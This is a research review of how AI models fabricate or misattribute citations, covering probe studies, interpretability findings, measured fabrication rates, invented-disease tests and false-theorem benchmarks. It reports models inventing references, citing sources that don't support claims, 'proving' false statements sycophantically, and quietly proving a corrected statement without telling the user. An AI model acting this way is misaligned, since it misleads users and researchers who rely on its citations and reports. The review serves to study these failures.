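If a model's internal activity differs when it writes a fabricated reference, researchers can try to detect the difference with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A common measure of a probe's success is *AUROC*, which here is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen fabricated reference higher than a randomly chosen real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

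Naboulsi first trained a probe on 4,026 true and false general statements. It separated true from false well on new statements of the same kind, with an AUROC of 0.947, but scored 0.434 at telling real references from fabricated ones written by the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. Probes he trained on randomly shuffled labels often scored as far from the chance level of 0.5, so what the probe had learned from general statements did not carry over to references.

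He then trained a new probe on 2,294 of the references themselves and tested it on 2,293 from different questions. It scored 0.886. It did not seem to be detecting harder questions, because a probe trained on a measure of question difficulty scored only 0.522 on the same task. That measure was crude, however, since it used four answers per question to estimate how readily the base model would cite anything at all.

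The result shows that a pattern in the model's activity goes with fabrication, but not that the model "knows" a reference is false, a conclusion Naboulsi's registered rules excluded in advance. The probe used activity averaged over the words of the reference itself, so the result doesn't show that the model could have detected the problem before it began writing. A probe can also detect a pattern that doesn't influence what the model writes. This one might only be responding to how familiar the names and titles are, since real references are more likely to cite works that appear often in training text.

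Probing had failed to transfer before. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had detected almost perfectly (AUROC 99.3%) when a model deliberately trained to write flawed code was doing so. On the errors of their own models after RLHF, it did no better than chance. In both cases the probe found one kind of falsehood and missed another, so a probe that does well on a test of general truthfulness may still miss invented references.

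Naboulsi ran the probe on the smallest model in his study, compressed to fit on his computer. He had registered the prediction for a 70-billion-parameter model, where it remains untested.

### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

Other researchers have examined what happens inside a model before it answers or declines. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break a model's internal activity into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and labelled an item "known" if the model got at least two of its details right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong.

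Some features were active almost only on the names of known items, and others almost only on unknown ones. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to the film *12 Angry Men*, and another to the invented title *20 Angry Men*. The same features distinguished known from unknown items across all four kinds of item. Results were similar in Llama 3.1.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened them artificially. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the post-trained Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent details about a nonexistent player it otherwise said it couldn't identify. On average, though, strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, and all the effects were weaker in the larger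 models.

The researchers had found the features in the base model, so base models may already distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training may connect that distinction to declining to answer. The mechanism works partly through the components that normally carry facts about a name forward to the answer, which draw less on the name when the "unknown" feature is strong.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a conversation, features associated with being unable to answer appear to be active by default. When the model recognises a name, other features suppress these default features and the model answers. It replied "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but for the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin it replied that it could find no definitive record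 of him. Strengthening the recognition features made it name an apparently random sport for Batkin.

This mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. The recognition features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors.

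The Karpathy answer, a corrupted citation, shows why a famous name in a question doesn't protect against false citations. Recognizing the name apparently kept the model from declining to answer, and it then used its general knowledge of Karpathy's field to produce a plausible title. A more obscure name would have been safer here, even though one might expect models to be more accurate about famous people.

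The evidence for this explanation is strong for a few examples but shows little about how often it applies. Lindsey and colleagues worked with a simplified copy of the model and got satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had to change the features a lot to see interesting effects, and strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues caution that a model's ability to recognise what it can recall may not extend to other kinds of self-knowledge.

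Both studies mainly tested names, but Lindsey and colleagues suggest that familiar topics can also make a model less likely to decline to answer. If so, a model asked whether naps cause hearing loss might be prone to invent evidence, because it could recognise both topics without having any study that connects them. Many new claims link familiar topics in this way. Researchers could test this by comparing pairs of equally familiar topics, some connected by real studies and some not, and measuring both the recognition features and the references the model produces.

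## Measured rates of fabricated and unsupporting citations

Controlled tests have found fabrication rates from zero to 98%. The rate varies greatly between models, and it also depends on how researchers ask for references and what they count as fabricated. Letting a model search removes most fabricated references but does much less to reduce references to real works that don't support the claim.

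### References from memory

Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models from eight developers their missing-reference test, built from 69 biomedical passages. The models were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and none could search the web. The researchers checked by hand every title that seemed to match a real paper.

Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no paper. Another 30.9% named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, while 12.0% named a real paper without such an identifier. Models declined in the remaining 1.7%. Only 14.9% of responses had every detail right.

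The overall figure depends heavily on which models the researchers chose, and they included several small ones. Mistral's Ministral 3B fabricated 98.4% of its responses, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated 10.2%. Together, the five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses and got every detail right in 31.8%. Topaz and colleagues point out that newer models may do better partly because their training text extends to a later date.

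Model size also seems to matter. When the test included models of different sizes from the same developer, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the share of responses that named a real paper with a working identifier rose from 0.9% at 8 billion parameters to 12.9% at 235 billion. This fits Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that models invent titles because they lack the capacity to store them all, although large models usually differ from small ones in other ways too.

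The passages may have been harder to cite than average. Fifty of the 69 had appeared in print with a fabricated reference, perhaps because a real one was difficult to find. A random sample of biomedical passages might therefore give a rate below 55.4%.

### How declining changes the rate

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests, responding that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, declined fewer than 3% of requests, and 13.0% of its responses were fabricated. Opus 4.8 therefore fabricated less often per request than Sonnet 4.5, but the references it supplied were more likely to be fabricated.

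For someone checking a reference from Opus 4.8, 21.3% is the better estimate of the chance that it is fabricated, because the requests the model declined don't affect whether this reference is real. The 10.2% figure, which includes those requests, would be more useful to a publisher estimating how many fabricated references the model would produce if a thousand authors each asked it for one.

If Opus 4.8 declined the requests it was least sure about, it answered the easier half. It still invented about a fifth of the references it gave, so it probably recognises only some of the gaps in its knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5, which declined 14.9% of requests, was the only other model to decline more than 3%. One would expect declining to be this rare if most developers train and select models on tests that give no credit for it.

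### Real papers with invented co-authors

Models that named a real paper usually got the journal and year right, but often got the authors wrong. Among the references with a working identifier, 97.1% had the correct journal and 95.8% the correct year, but only 51.7% had a correct author list. In most of the incorrect lists, only the first author was right. The scoring accepted "et al." after any number of correct names, so a model could have avoided this error by writing "et al." after the first author.

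The likely reason, which the study did not test, is that researchers usually cite a six-author paper in their text by the first author's surname, "et al." and a year. That surname will therefore appear near the topic in the model's training data much more often than the other five. The model has also learned to list several authors in a full reference, so it fills the remaining places with plausible names.

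Finding a real paper and describing it correctly seem to be separate abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 76.6%. But Opus 4.6 gave the right authors for 78.7% of those papers, and Sonnet 4.5 for only 28.7%. Opus 4.6 got every detail right in 54.6% of its responses, the highest rate of any model.

### Two studies of clinical references

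Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, found a much lower fabrication rate. They turned 70 recommendations from the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons into questions. Five medical students each put all 70 to ChatGPT-5 and asked for references. Of the 2,736 references, 7.13% were fabricated and 49.34% were correct in all seven details checked. The most common error was a wrong PubMed identifier, in 37.28% of references, followed by a wrong title, in 30.70%. Author errors affected 16.23%, so invented co-authors were much less of a problem than in the other study.

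ChatGPT-5 could search the web on its own during the test, so some of the references probably came from search results rather than memory. Nobody can tell how many, because the researchers did not record when it searched.

Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 with search switched off. They asked each model for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with conditions such as brain haemorrhage. The references had to date from 2020 or later, and the researchers instructed the models not to fabricate any. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which model had produced each one. DeepSeek-V3 had fabricated 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. The shares of references with any kind of bibliographic error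 were 23%, 69% and 73% respectively.

| Study | Could the models search? | What they had to supply | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | No | The missing reference for a given passage | 55.4% of responses |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Yes, but the researchers did not record when the model did | References for answers about orthopaedic guidelines | 7.13% of references |
| Seifi and Seyfi | No | Ten recent references on a broad topic | 8%, 27% and 50% of references, depending on the model |

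The tasks differ in how much choice they allow. A model asked for any ten papers on blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage can cite famous trials, but one asked to fill the gap in a particular sentence may need a paper whose details it can't reliably reproduce. This could be why DeepSeek did so well in neurocritical care, where 77% of its references were entirely correct. When Topaz and colleagues tested the closely related DeepSeek-V3.1 on their passages, it named a real paper with a working identifier in only 45.4% of responses. The versions and settings also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

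Different definitions of fabrication account for another part of the gap. Bernstein and colleagues counted a real work as fabricated if PubMed did not list it, which makes 7.13% too high. But they usually recorded titles that ChatGPT-5 had cut short or blended from two similar papers as title errors rather than fabrications. Many of these references would count as fabricated under the rule in the study of 26 models, which required a title to be at least 90% similar to a real one. Since almost a third of the titles were wrong, that rule could give a rate several times as high.

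All three studies asked models directly for references, which makes post-trained models fabricate more often, so the measured rates may not apply when a model cites something unprompted. The rates also don't measure how many fabricated references reach print, because authors choose which references to keep.

It is hard to tell from such figures how much models have improved over time. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) report in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* that Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. GPT-4o mini had a rate of 7.9% in an earlier study that used one of the same orthopaedic guidelines, close to ChatGPT-5's 7.13%. Bernstein and colleagues caution against treating this as a comparison of the two models, because the prompts, accounts and search settings differed.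 GPT-4o mini's rate does suggest that well-covered guidelines are a fairly easy subject even for a small model.

### Topics with less research

Linardon and colleagues tested the effect of the topic directly. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o to write six literature reviews on three mental disorders, with at least 20 citations in each review. Major depressive disorder is widely known and heavily researched, binge eating disorder less so, and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance) least of all. For each disorder, the model wrote one general review and one about digital treatments, such as apps.

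GPT-4o fabricated 4 of its 68 citations on depression (6%), 17 of 60 on binge eating disorder (28%) and 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder (29%). Among its citations of real papers, only 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder were correct in every detail, compared with 64% of those on depression.

Asking for a specialised review made no significant difference to the overall fabrication rate, which was 24% in specialised reviews and 17% in general ones (P = 0.21). Chance could easily produce that gap in so few citations, but the sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect of specialised prompts. The specialised review had a clearly higher rate only for binge eating disorder (46% compared with 17%), and it had a lower rate for body dysmorphic disorder (24% compared with 32%).

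The difference between disorders is larger, but less certain than it looks. The statistical test treated the 176 citations as independent, although they came from only six reviews. If GPT-4o started one review badly, that could affect a dozen citations. Several reviews of each disorder would have shown how much the rate varies from one attempt to the next.

Other evidence also makes it likely that models fabricate more references when a topic has less literature, though how much more is unclear. In the neurocritical care study, the three models together fabricated 6.7% of references on blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage, where trials have enrolled thousands of patients. They fabricated 50% on the use of several brain monitors at once, which has no large randomised trials. Seifi and Seyfi noticed this pattern after collecting the data and call it exploratory. Naboulsi's comparison of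 obscure and famous works gave a similar result when models received only the question.

Even body dysmorphic disorder has an established literature, so the fabrication rate could be well above 29% for a claim that contradicts experts and that nobody has studied.

An identifier is only weak evidence that a citation is real. GPT-4o attached a DOI to 33 of its 35 fabricated citations, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. A missing identifier is also a weak sign of fabrication. Together, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 omitted identifiers from 54.1% of their fabricated references and 26.0% of their other references, so nearly half of the fabricated ones still had an identifier.

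### The chance that ten references are all real

Readers usually get references in batches. Suppose that each reference has a 7.13% chance of being fabricated, as in the orthopaedic study, and that the errors are independent. The chance that ten references contain no fabrication is then

(1 − 0.0713)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48,

or about 48%. At 21.3%, the rate for the references that Claude Opus 4.8 supplied from memory, it is

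(1 − 0.213)¹⁰ ≈ 0.09,

or about 9%. The second figure also assumes that the model would do as well when asked for ten references at once as it did when asked for one.

However, errors tend to cluster in the same answers. In the neurocritical care study, Grok-4 fabricated half of its references overall. If each reference had independently had a 50% chance of being fabricated, about one in a thousand sets of ten would have contained no fabrications. One of Grok-4's ten sets contained none, and two contained nine each. The orthopaedic results show the same clustering, with 49.34% of references fully correct. If errors were independent, an answer with eight references, the median number, would have about a 0.4% chance of being entirely correct. The actual share of entirely correct answers was 8.00%. Some answers had fewer references, but even with six, the expected share would be only 1.4%.

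Errors can cluster within an answer for several reasons. All the references concern the same topic, so if the model has little information about it, errors are more likely in all of them. If the system searches before answering, every reference can be more accurate. The model also writes each reference as a continuation of the text so far, so an invented one may make another more likely.

When fabricated references cluster in certain answers, more answers are clean, with no fabricated references, than the simple calculation suggests, but the others contain more of them. Suppose a model never fabricates references on half of all questions and fabricates 14.26% of them on the other half, so its average is still 7.13%. With ten references per answer, all of its answers to the easy questions will be clean, but only about 21% of its answers to the hard ones will be. Overall, about 61% of answers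 will be clean, compared with 48% in the simple calculation. Somebody checking an unfamiliar claim is probably asking a hard question, so 21% would be the more realistic figure for them. Once they find one fabricated reference in an answer, they have good reason to suspect the others.

### When the model can search

Legal research companies were among the first to sell systems that search a trusted database before answering. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues tested three of these systems, Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, on more than 200 preregistered questions. They found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Westlaw's tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two and was accurate only 42% of the time.

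In these figures, a response counted as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a proposition. A tool could therefore fail by misstating the law without inventing a case, so the figures don't measure how often tools fabricate citations. They also describe versions that are more than two years old, which makes them weak evidence of how the same products perform today.

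*SourceCheckup*, an automated system for checking medical answers, distinguishes fabricated citations from unsupporting ones. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, used it on answers to 1,200 questions, which GPT-4 had written from medical web pages and an online forum. The system splits each answer into individual statements, downloads the cited pages and asks GPT-4 whether each page supports each statement. On a sample of 284 statement-source pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time.

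Models without web access gave links that worked only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with web search did not invent links, but about 30% of its statements had no support in any source it cited. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The test was generous, counting a statement as supported if any source in the answer supported it, even one cited for something else.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, covers seven models and 800 questions. A later model, GPT-4o with web search, did no better. About 30% of its statements were again unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. Across all the models, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported.

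### Dead links in deep-research reports

Models can invent links even when they search the web. *Deep-research agents* are systems that search the web many times and then write a long report. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, compared two of these with eight models that search in a simpler way. They tested every link and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted a dead link as hallucinated only if the archive had no copy, since a copy meant the page had once existed.

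By this measure, 3.0% to 13.3% of each system's links were hallucinated. The deep-research agents had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the simpler systems. But that gap comes entirely from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, which had the highest rate and supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the simpler systems. With only two agents that differ this much, the study can't establish that deep research in general produces more hallucinated links.

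The Gemini agent also gave more links per report than OpenAI's agent, about 113 compared with about 41. A reader could therefore expect around 15 hallucinated links in each Gemini report and one or two in each OpenAI report.

The archive is incomplete, so some of these links may have led to real pages that it never saved. A citation can also give a made-up address for a real article, which would make it corrupted rather than fabricated. Dead links therefore only approximate how often these systems cite sources that don't exist.

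The rate of dead links also varies by subject. In a second set of 2,177 expert-written questions, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare and medicine did not work, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. These figures include links to pages that once existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate for healthcare was only 5.3%, so the rate depends on the model as well as the subject.

Checking whether a cited page exists is not enough to establish whether a claim is true. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, describes a report that correctly gave the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as $35 billion but cited a page that appears never to have existed. Another report claimed that the British competition authority had closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024. It cited a real page about the right case, but that page gave the closing date as 3 November.

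### Real sources that don't support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in longer reports. They gave 14 models a web search tool and asked them to answer research questions in reports with citations. For each citation, a program tested the link, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts attributed to it. The table shows the results for five of the models.

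| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

All of GPT-5.4's links worked, and nearly all led to a page on the right topic, but fewer than half of those pages supported the claim they were cited for. Citations to on-topic pages that don't support the claim are the hardest to catch for a reader who only glances at the sources.

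More searching made the citations less likely to support the claims. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suggest that a model combining many pages loses track of which fact came from which page. That is plausible, but the experiment varied only the amount of searching and did not examine how the models combined the pages.

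The method probably overstates how many claims lack support. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every preceding sentence without its own citation. Some of those sentences may have been the model's own reasoning, which the source was never meant to support. A claim also failed if the judge was uncertain. The researchers checked only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand. All the models faced the same rules, so the differences between them are more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The fall with more searching could partly reflect changes in how the reports were written, for example if longer ones had fewer citations.

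The medical comparison suggests that retrieval removes much of the fabrication but leaves many of the unsupporting citations that models also produce without search. Models without search had both faults, because an invented page can't support anything and their real links often didn't support the answer either. GPT-4 with search had about as many fully supported answers as any model in the study. Most of the bad citations that remain with retrieval would probably pass a check that the cited page exists.

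Most studies of references that AI models produce from memory check only the bibliographic details, so there is little evidence of how often those references support the claims they are cited for. Seifi and Seyfi report that none of the fully accurate references in their sample was off topic, but a paper can be on topic and still contradict the claim.

An answer can be unsafe even when all its references are real. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) put ten questions from parents to five AI systems in April 2025. The questions were about surgery for hypospadias, a genital malformation that some boys are born with. Reviewers could verify every reference from OpenEvidence, a specialised medical system. Eight clinicians then rated all 50 answers for safety without knowing which system had written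 them. They gave nine ratings of severely unsafe, five of them to OpenEvidence. Those nine ratings concerned only five answers, which is too few to rank the systems.

The evidence closest to the case of a new claim comes from *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built from unsolved questions in biomedical research. Nearly all the works the models cited existed, but one model, GLM-5.1, invented identifiers, mostly for clinical trials. One AI judge rated 4,649 citations to real works and found that 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported it in part, and 15.9% cited the wrong paper. Another AI judge put the share citing the wrong paper at 10.6%.

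The large middle group, papers that support a claim only in part, may matter most here. On an unsolved question, such a paper may establish one step of the argument while the conclusion remains a guess, much as a real study of naps and blood pressure might be cited for a claim about hearing. A reader who opens the paper will find something relevant, and has to compare the exact claim with what the researchers measured to see what is missing. *OpenBioRQ* found no detectable association between citing the wrong paper and whether the answer was otherwise grounded.

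## Tests in which the claim itself is false or invented

Checking whether a model's evidence is real usually requires a literature search. Researchers can avoid most of that work by asking about a disease they made up or a theorem they know is false. No real study of the disease or valid proof of the theorem can exist, so any support the model gives must be unsound. It is harder to tell whether the model invented that support or repeated a bad source, because the answers can look the same.

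### The bixonimania experiment

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team began circulating reports of an eye condition they had invented. They called it bixonimania, linked it to computer screens, and gave it symptoms that included sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. They made the hoax easy to spot. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one preprint contains the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

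By April 2024 chatbots were describing bixonimania as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of these answers responded to questions about discoloured eyelids that didn't mention bixonimania. Some scientists also cited the preprints, apparently without reading them, and a journal later retracted an article that cited them.

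The chatbots mostly repeated claims from the preprints. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how material from the internet reaches a model through its training data. But developers usually need more than a few months to train and release a model, so at least some of the chatbots probably found the preprints through web search. One chatbot also gave a figure for how common the invented disease was. It is unclear whether the chatbot copied that figure from a preprint or made it up.

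A reference to one of these preprints would not have been fabricated, corrupted or unsupporting, because the preprint existed until the server removed it and did describe the condition. The reference would have passed an existence check, as well as a support check limited to the relevant sentence. The warnings were obvious only to someone who read the rest of the paper.

To measure invention, researchers need a made-up condition that nobody has written about, so that the model has nothing to repeat.

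### Invented details in clinical cases

In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested six AI models at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, using 300 fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up medical detail. Medical Economics (2025) describes the cases as written by physicians. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* cites as examples a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The models went along with the invented detail in 50% to 82% of their outputs, depending on the model.

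The researchers then repeated the test with one added line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. This cut the errors "nearly in half", according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. The models could therefore treat some of the invented terms as doubtful but didn't do so by default. Naboulsi's prompt, which described admitting uncertainty as better than giving a wrong citation, had a similar effect on references.

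The rates don't measure how often the models invented a mechanism, because an answer counted as an error if it treated the detail as real, whether it merely mentioned the blood test or also explained what a high reading means. Mount Sinai reports that models often confidently explained conditions that don't exist, but gives no separate figure for this. It would also help to know how the warning affects answers about rare but genuine conditions, since a model that doubted every unfamiliar term would get a perfect score on these cases but be of little use to a doctor.

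In May and June 2026, Allaf and Ozcan ran a similar test on orthodontics, the straightening of teeth, for *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (2026). Five models answered 100 questions without web search, and 45 of the questions contained something invented, such as a nonexistent bracket system listed among real ones. Only 50 of the 225 answers to these 45 questions expressed any doubt. The share was 42.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.9% for Llama 3.3.

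Making the invented element more prominent did not reduce errors that could change a patient's treatment, such as a detailed description of a protocol that doesn't exist. Allaf and Ozcan found such errors in 24.8% of answers when the invention was a passing detail in a realistic question, 29.0% when it was the subject of the question, and 1.8% when the question contained nothing invented. Part of the gap between questions with and without inventions comes from the scoring rules, because an answer could count as describing a fabricated protocol only if the question contained an invented element.

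To detect doubt, software searched the answers for 36 patterns of wording, so it may have missed doubt that was phrased differently. Two people who coded a sample of 50 answers agreed on 44 of them. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the study is weak evidence about models released in 2026.

In a larger Mount Sinai study, published in February 2026, researchers used more than a million prompts to test how models handle false medical claims placed in realistic hospital notes and social media discussions. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives the number of models as nine, while Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) gives it as 20. According to Reuters, errors in doctors' discharge notes misled the models more often than errors in social media posts. The study is mainly evidence about how models repeat false claims they are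 given. It also suggests that models are more likely to accept a false claim when it appears to come from an authority.

### How a citation changes a model's judgement

A citation is another sign of authority that researchers can add to a claim without changing anything else. Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 82,000 false claims in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*. They presented each claim in three versions: alone, with a randomly chosen source, and with a source that suited its topic. For example, they attributed the false claim that the Backstreet Boys formed in 1998 to experts at PopCulture.com.

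GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate rose from 24.0% with no source to 63.6% with a random source and 61.0% with a suitable one. Two smaller models, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B, had higher rates to begin with, and their rates rose by 8 to 19 percentage points.

Another model, GPT-4.1, judged the answers in this study. It had been right only 75.2% of the time on a standard test of spotting hallucinations, and it couldn't look up sources. It sometimes marked an answer as a hallucination because the source was implausible, so a model could lose points for repeating a badly matched source, regardless of how it responded to the claim. This may be why random sources had the larger effect, but it is less likely to explain GPT-4o-mini's rise with suitable sources, which was almost as large.

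*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) uses a better design, with true claims as well as false ones. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, contains 110,282 claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each claim appears alone, with a real citation, and with an invented one. Three models answered the full set, and another four answered a balanced sample of 15,000 prompts.

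This benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of non-refusal answers that an automated judge labels as hallucinated. The judge is told whether the claim is true. If the claim is false, a hallucination is roughly an answer that accepts it. If the claim is true, Khurana and colleagues interpret a hallucination as a denial of a correct fact. But the judge gives only a yes or no, so an answer that accepts a true claim and repeats the invented citation might also count. The rate doesn't measure how often a model invents references or mechanisms of its own.

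On false claims, the models reacted in opposite ways:

| Effect of an invented citation on a false claim | Models |
|---|---|
| Fewer hallucinations, by 6.5 to 13.9 percentage points | Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 mini |
| More hallucinations, by up to 4.6 points | Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 4 31B, Phi-4 Mini |
| No significant change | DeepSeek V3.2 |

The first group seems to have become more sceptical, but these three models also had the largest increases in errors on true claims. An invented citation raised their error rates on those claims by 22.3 points for Llama, 19.6 for GPT 5.4 mini and 15.0 for Claude. The simplest explanation is that a citation made these models more likely to reject any claim, true or false, without making them better at telling the two apart.

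Errors on true claims rose in the other four models too, by 3.2 to 10.2 points. In Khurana and colleagues' figures, a true claim with an invented citation is the worst condition for five of the seven models, although they conclude that it is the worst for all seven. Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2 made more errors on false claims with no citation.

Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, so the effect doesn't depend on the models detecting a fake. The general knowledge results need more caution because their "real" citations came from papers on unrelated subjects. Invented citations also did the most harm in that category, with error rates on true claims of up to 78%.

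The prestige of the invented source made no consistent difference, and a made-up article in an obscure journal had about the same effect as one in a leading journal. The position of the citation mattered more. Opening with "According to" and the source was one of the two riskiest formats for five of the seven models, while giving only an author's name and a year was the safest for six. Someone who pastes a claim into a second chatbot to check it may therefore get a different verdict depending on whether and how they include the references.

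### Proofs of false theorems

Mathematics allows a stricter test of invented reasoning because a false theorem has no valid proof. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) started with problems from 2025 school competitions, most of which were too recent to be in the models' training data. They had GPT-5-mini use each problem's solution to turn the problem into a false but plausible statement. A team member who had won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad then refined the wording and discarded statements that were meaningless or too easy to recognize as false.

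This left 504 false statements. Ten models tried to prove them, with no hint that anything was wrong. An automated judge recorded whether each model noticed the flaw or produced a "proof" of the false statement. The judge agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 250 answers. Petrov and colleagues call producing such a "proof" *sycophancy*, or uncritically accepting what a user asserts.

They also gave the models the original, true versions. The last two columns of this table cover only proof problems, split by whether the model could prove the true version.

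| Model | "Proved" the false statement, all problems | True version solved | True version not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| Grok-4 | 43.4% | 41.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1% | 55.6% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 70.9% |

Most models accepted more false statements when they couldn't solve the original problem. Users who ask about open questions are in this position, because the model has no known answer to recall. But GPT-5 also "proved" the false version of about a fifth of the problems whose true version it could prove. Across the ten models, those that solved more problems tended to accept fewer false ones, but DeepSeek-V3.1 had one of the best records on the true versions and the worst record on the false ones.

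One of the altered problems shows how a proof can hide its gap. Let N be 10¹⁰⁰ and c a fixed positive integer. The problem concerns functions f that assign an integer to every integer from N upwards and satisfy

f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y)

for all x and y. Only the function that is zero everywhere does this. The altered version asks for a proof that a nonzero function does too. A flawed proof might run like this:

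1. Choose any values for f on the numbers that can't be written as xy + c.
2. Every other number equals xy + c for some smaller x and y, so set its value to f(x) + f(y).
3. The equation now holds everywhere. The first choices were free, so f doesn't have to be zero.

The second step wrongly assumes that a number can be written as xy + c in only one way. Both 2N × 6N and 3N × 4N equal 12N², so f(12N² + c) would have to equal both f(2N) + f(6N) and f(3N) + f(4N). The first step allowed f to take any values at 2N, 3N, 4N and 6N, so one sum could be 1 and the other 0. The assumption is unstated, so a reader who checks only the written steps could easily miss it. Readers can miss a gap in an invented causal mechanism for the same reason, and counterexamples are harder to find in biology than in arithmetic.

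Petrov and colleagues also tested the effect of presenting a false theorem as the model's own. They asked the model for a new theorem, replaced its reply with a false theorem from their set, and then asked for a proof. The rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 percentage points. The setup is artificial, but it resembles cases where an AI system proposes a new claim and then looks for support.

Telling the model to check the statement before trying to prove it helped most, lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34.1 points. Most of the improvement came from answers in which the model corrected the statement and proved the new version without telling the user about the mistake. The proof may be valid, but a user who doesn't compare its conclusion with the original statement could believe that the false claim has been proved.

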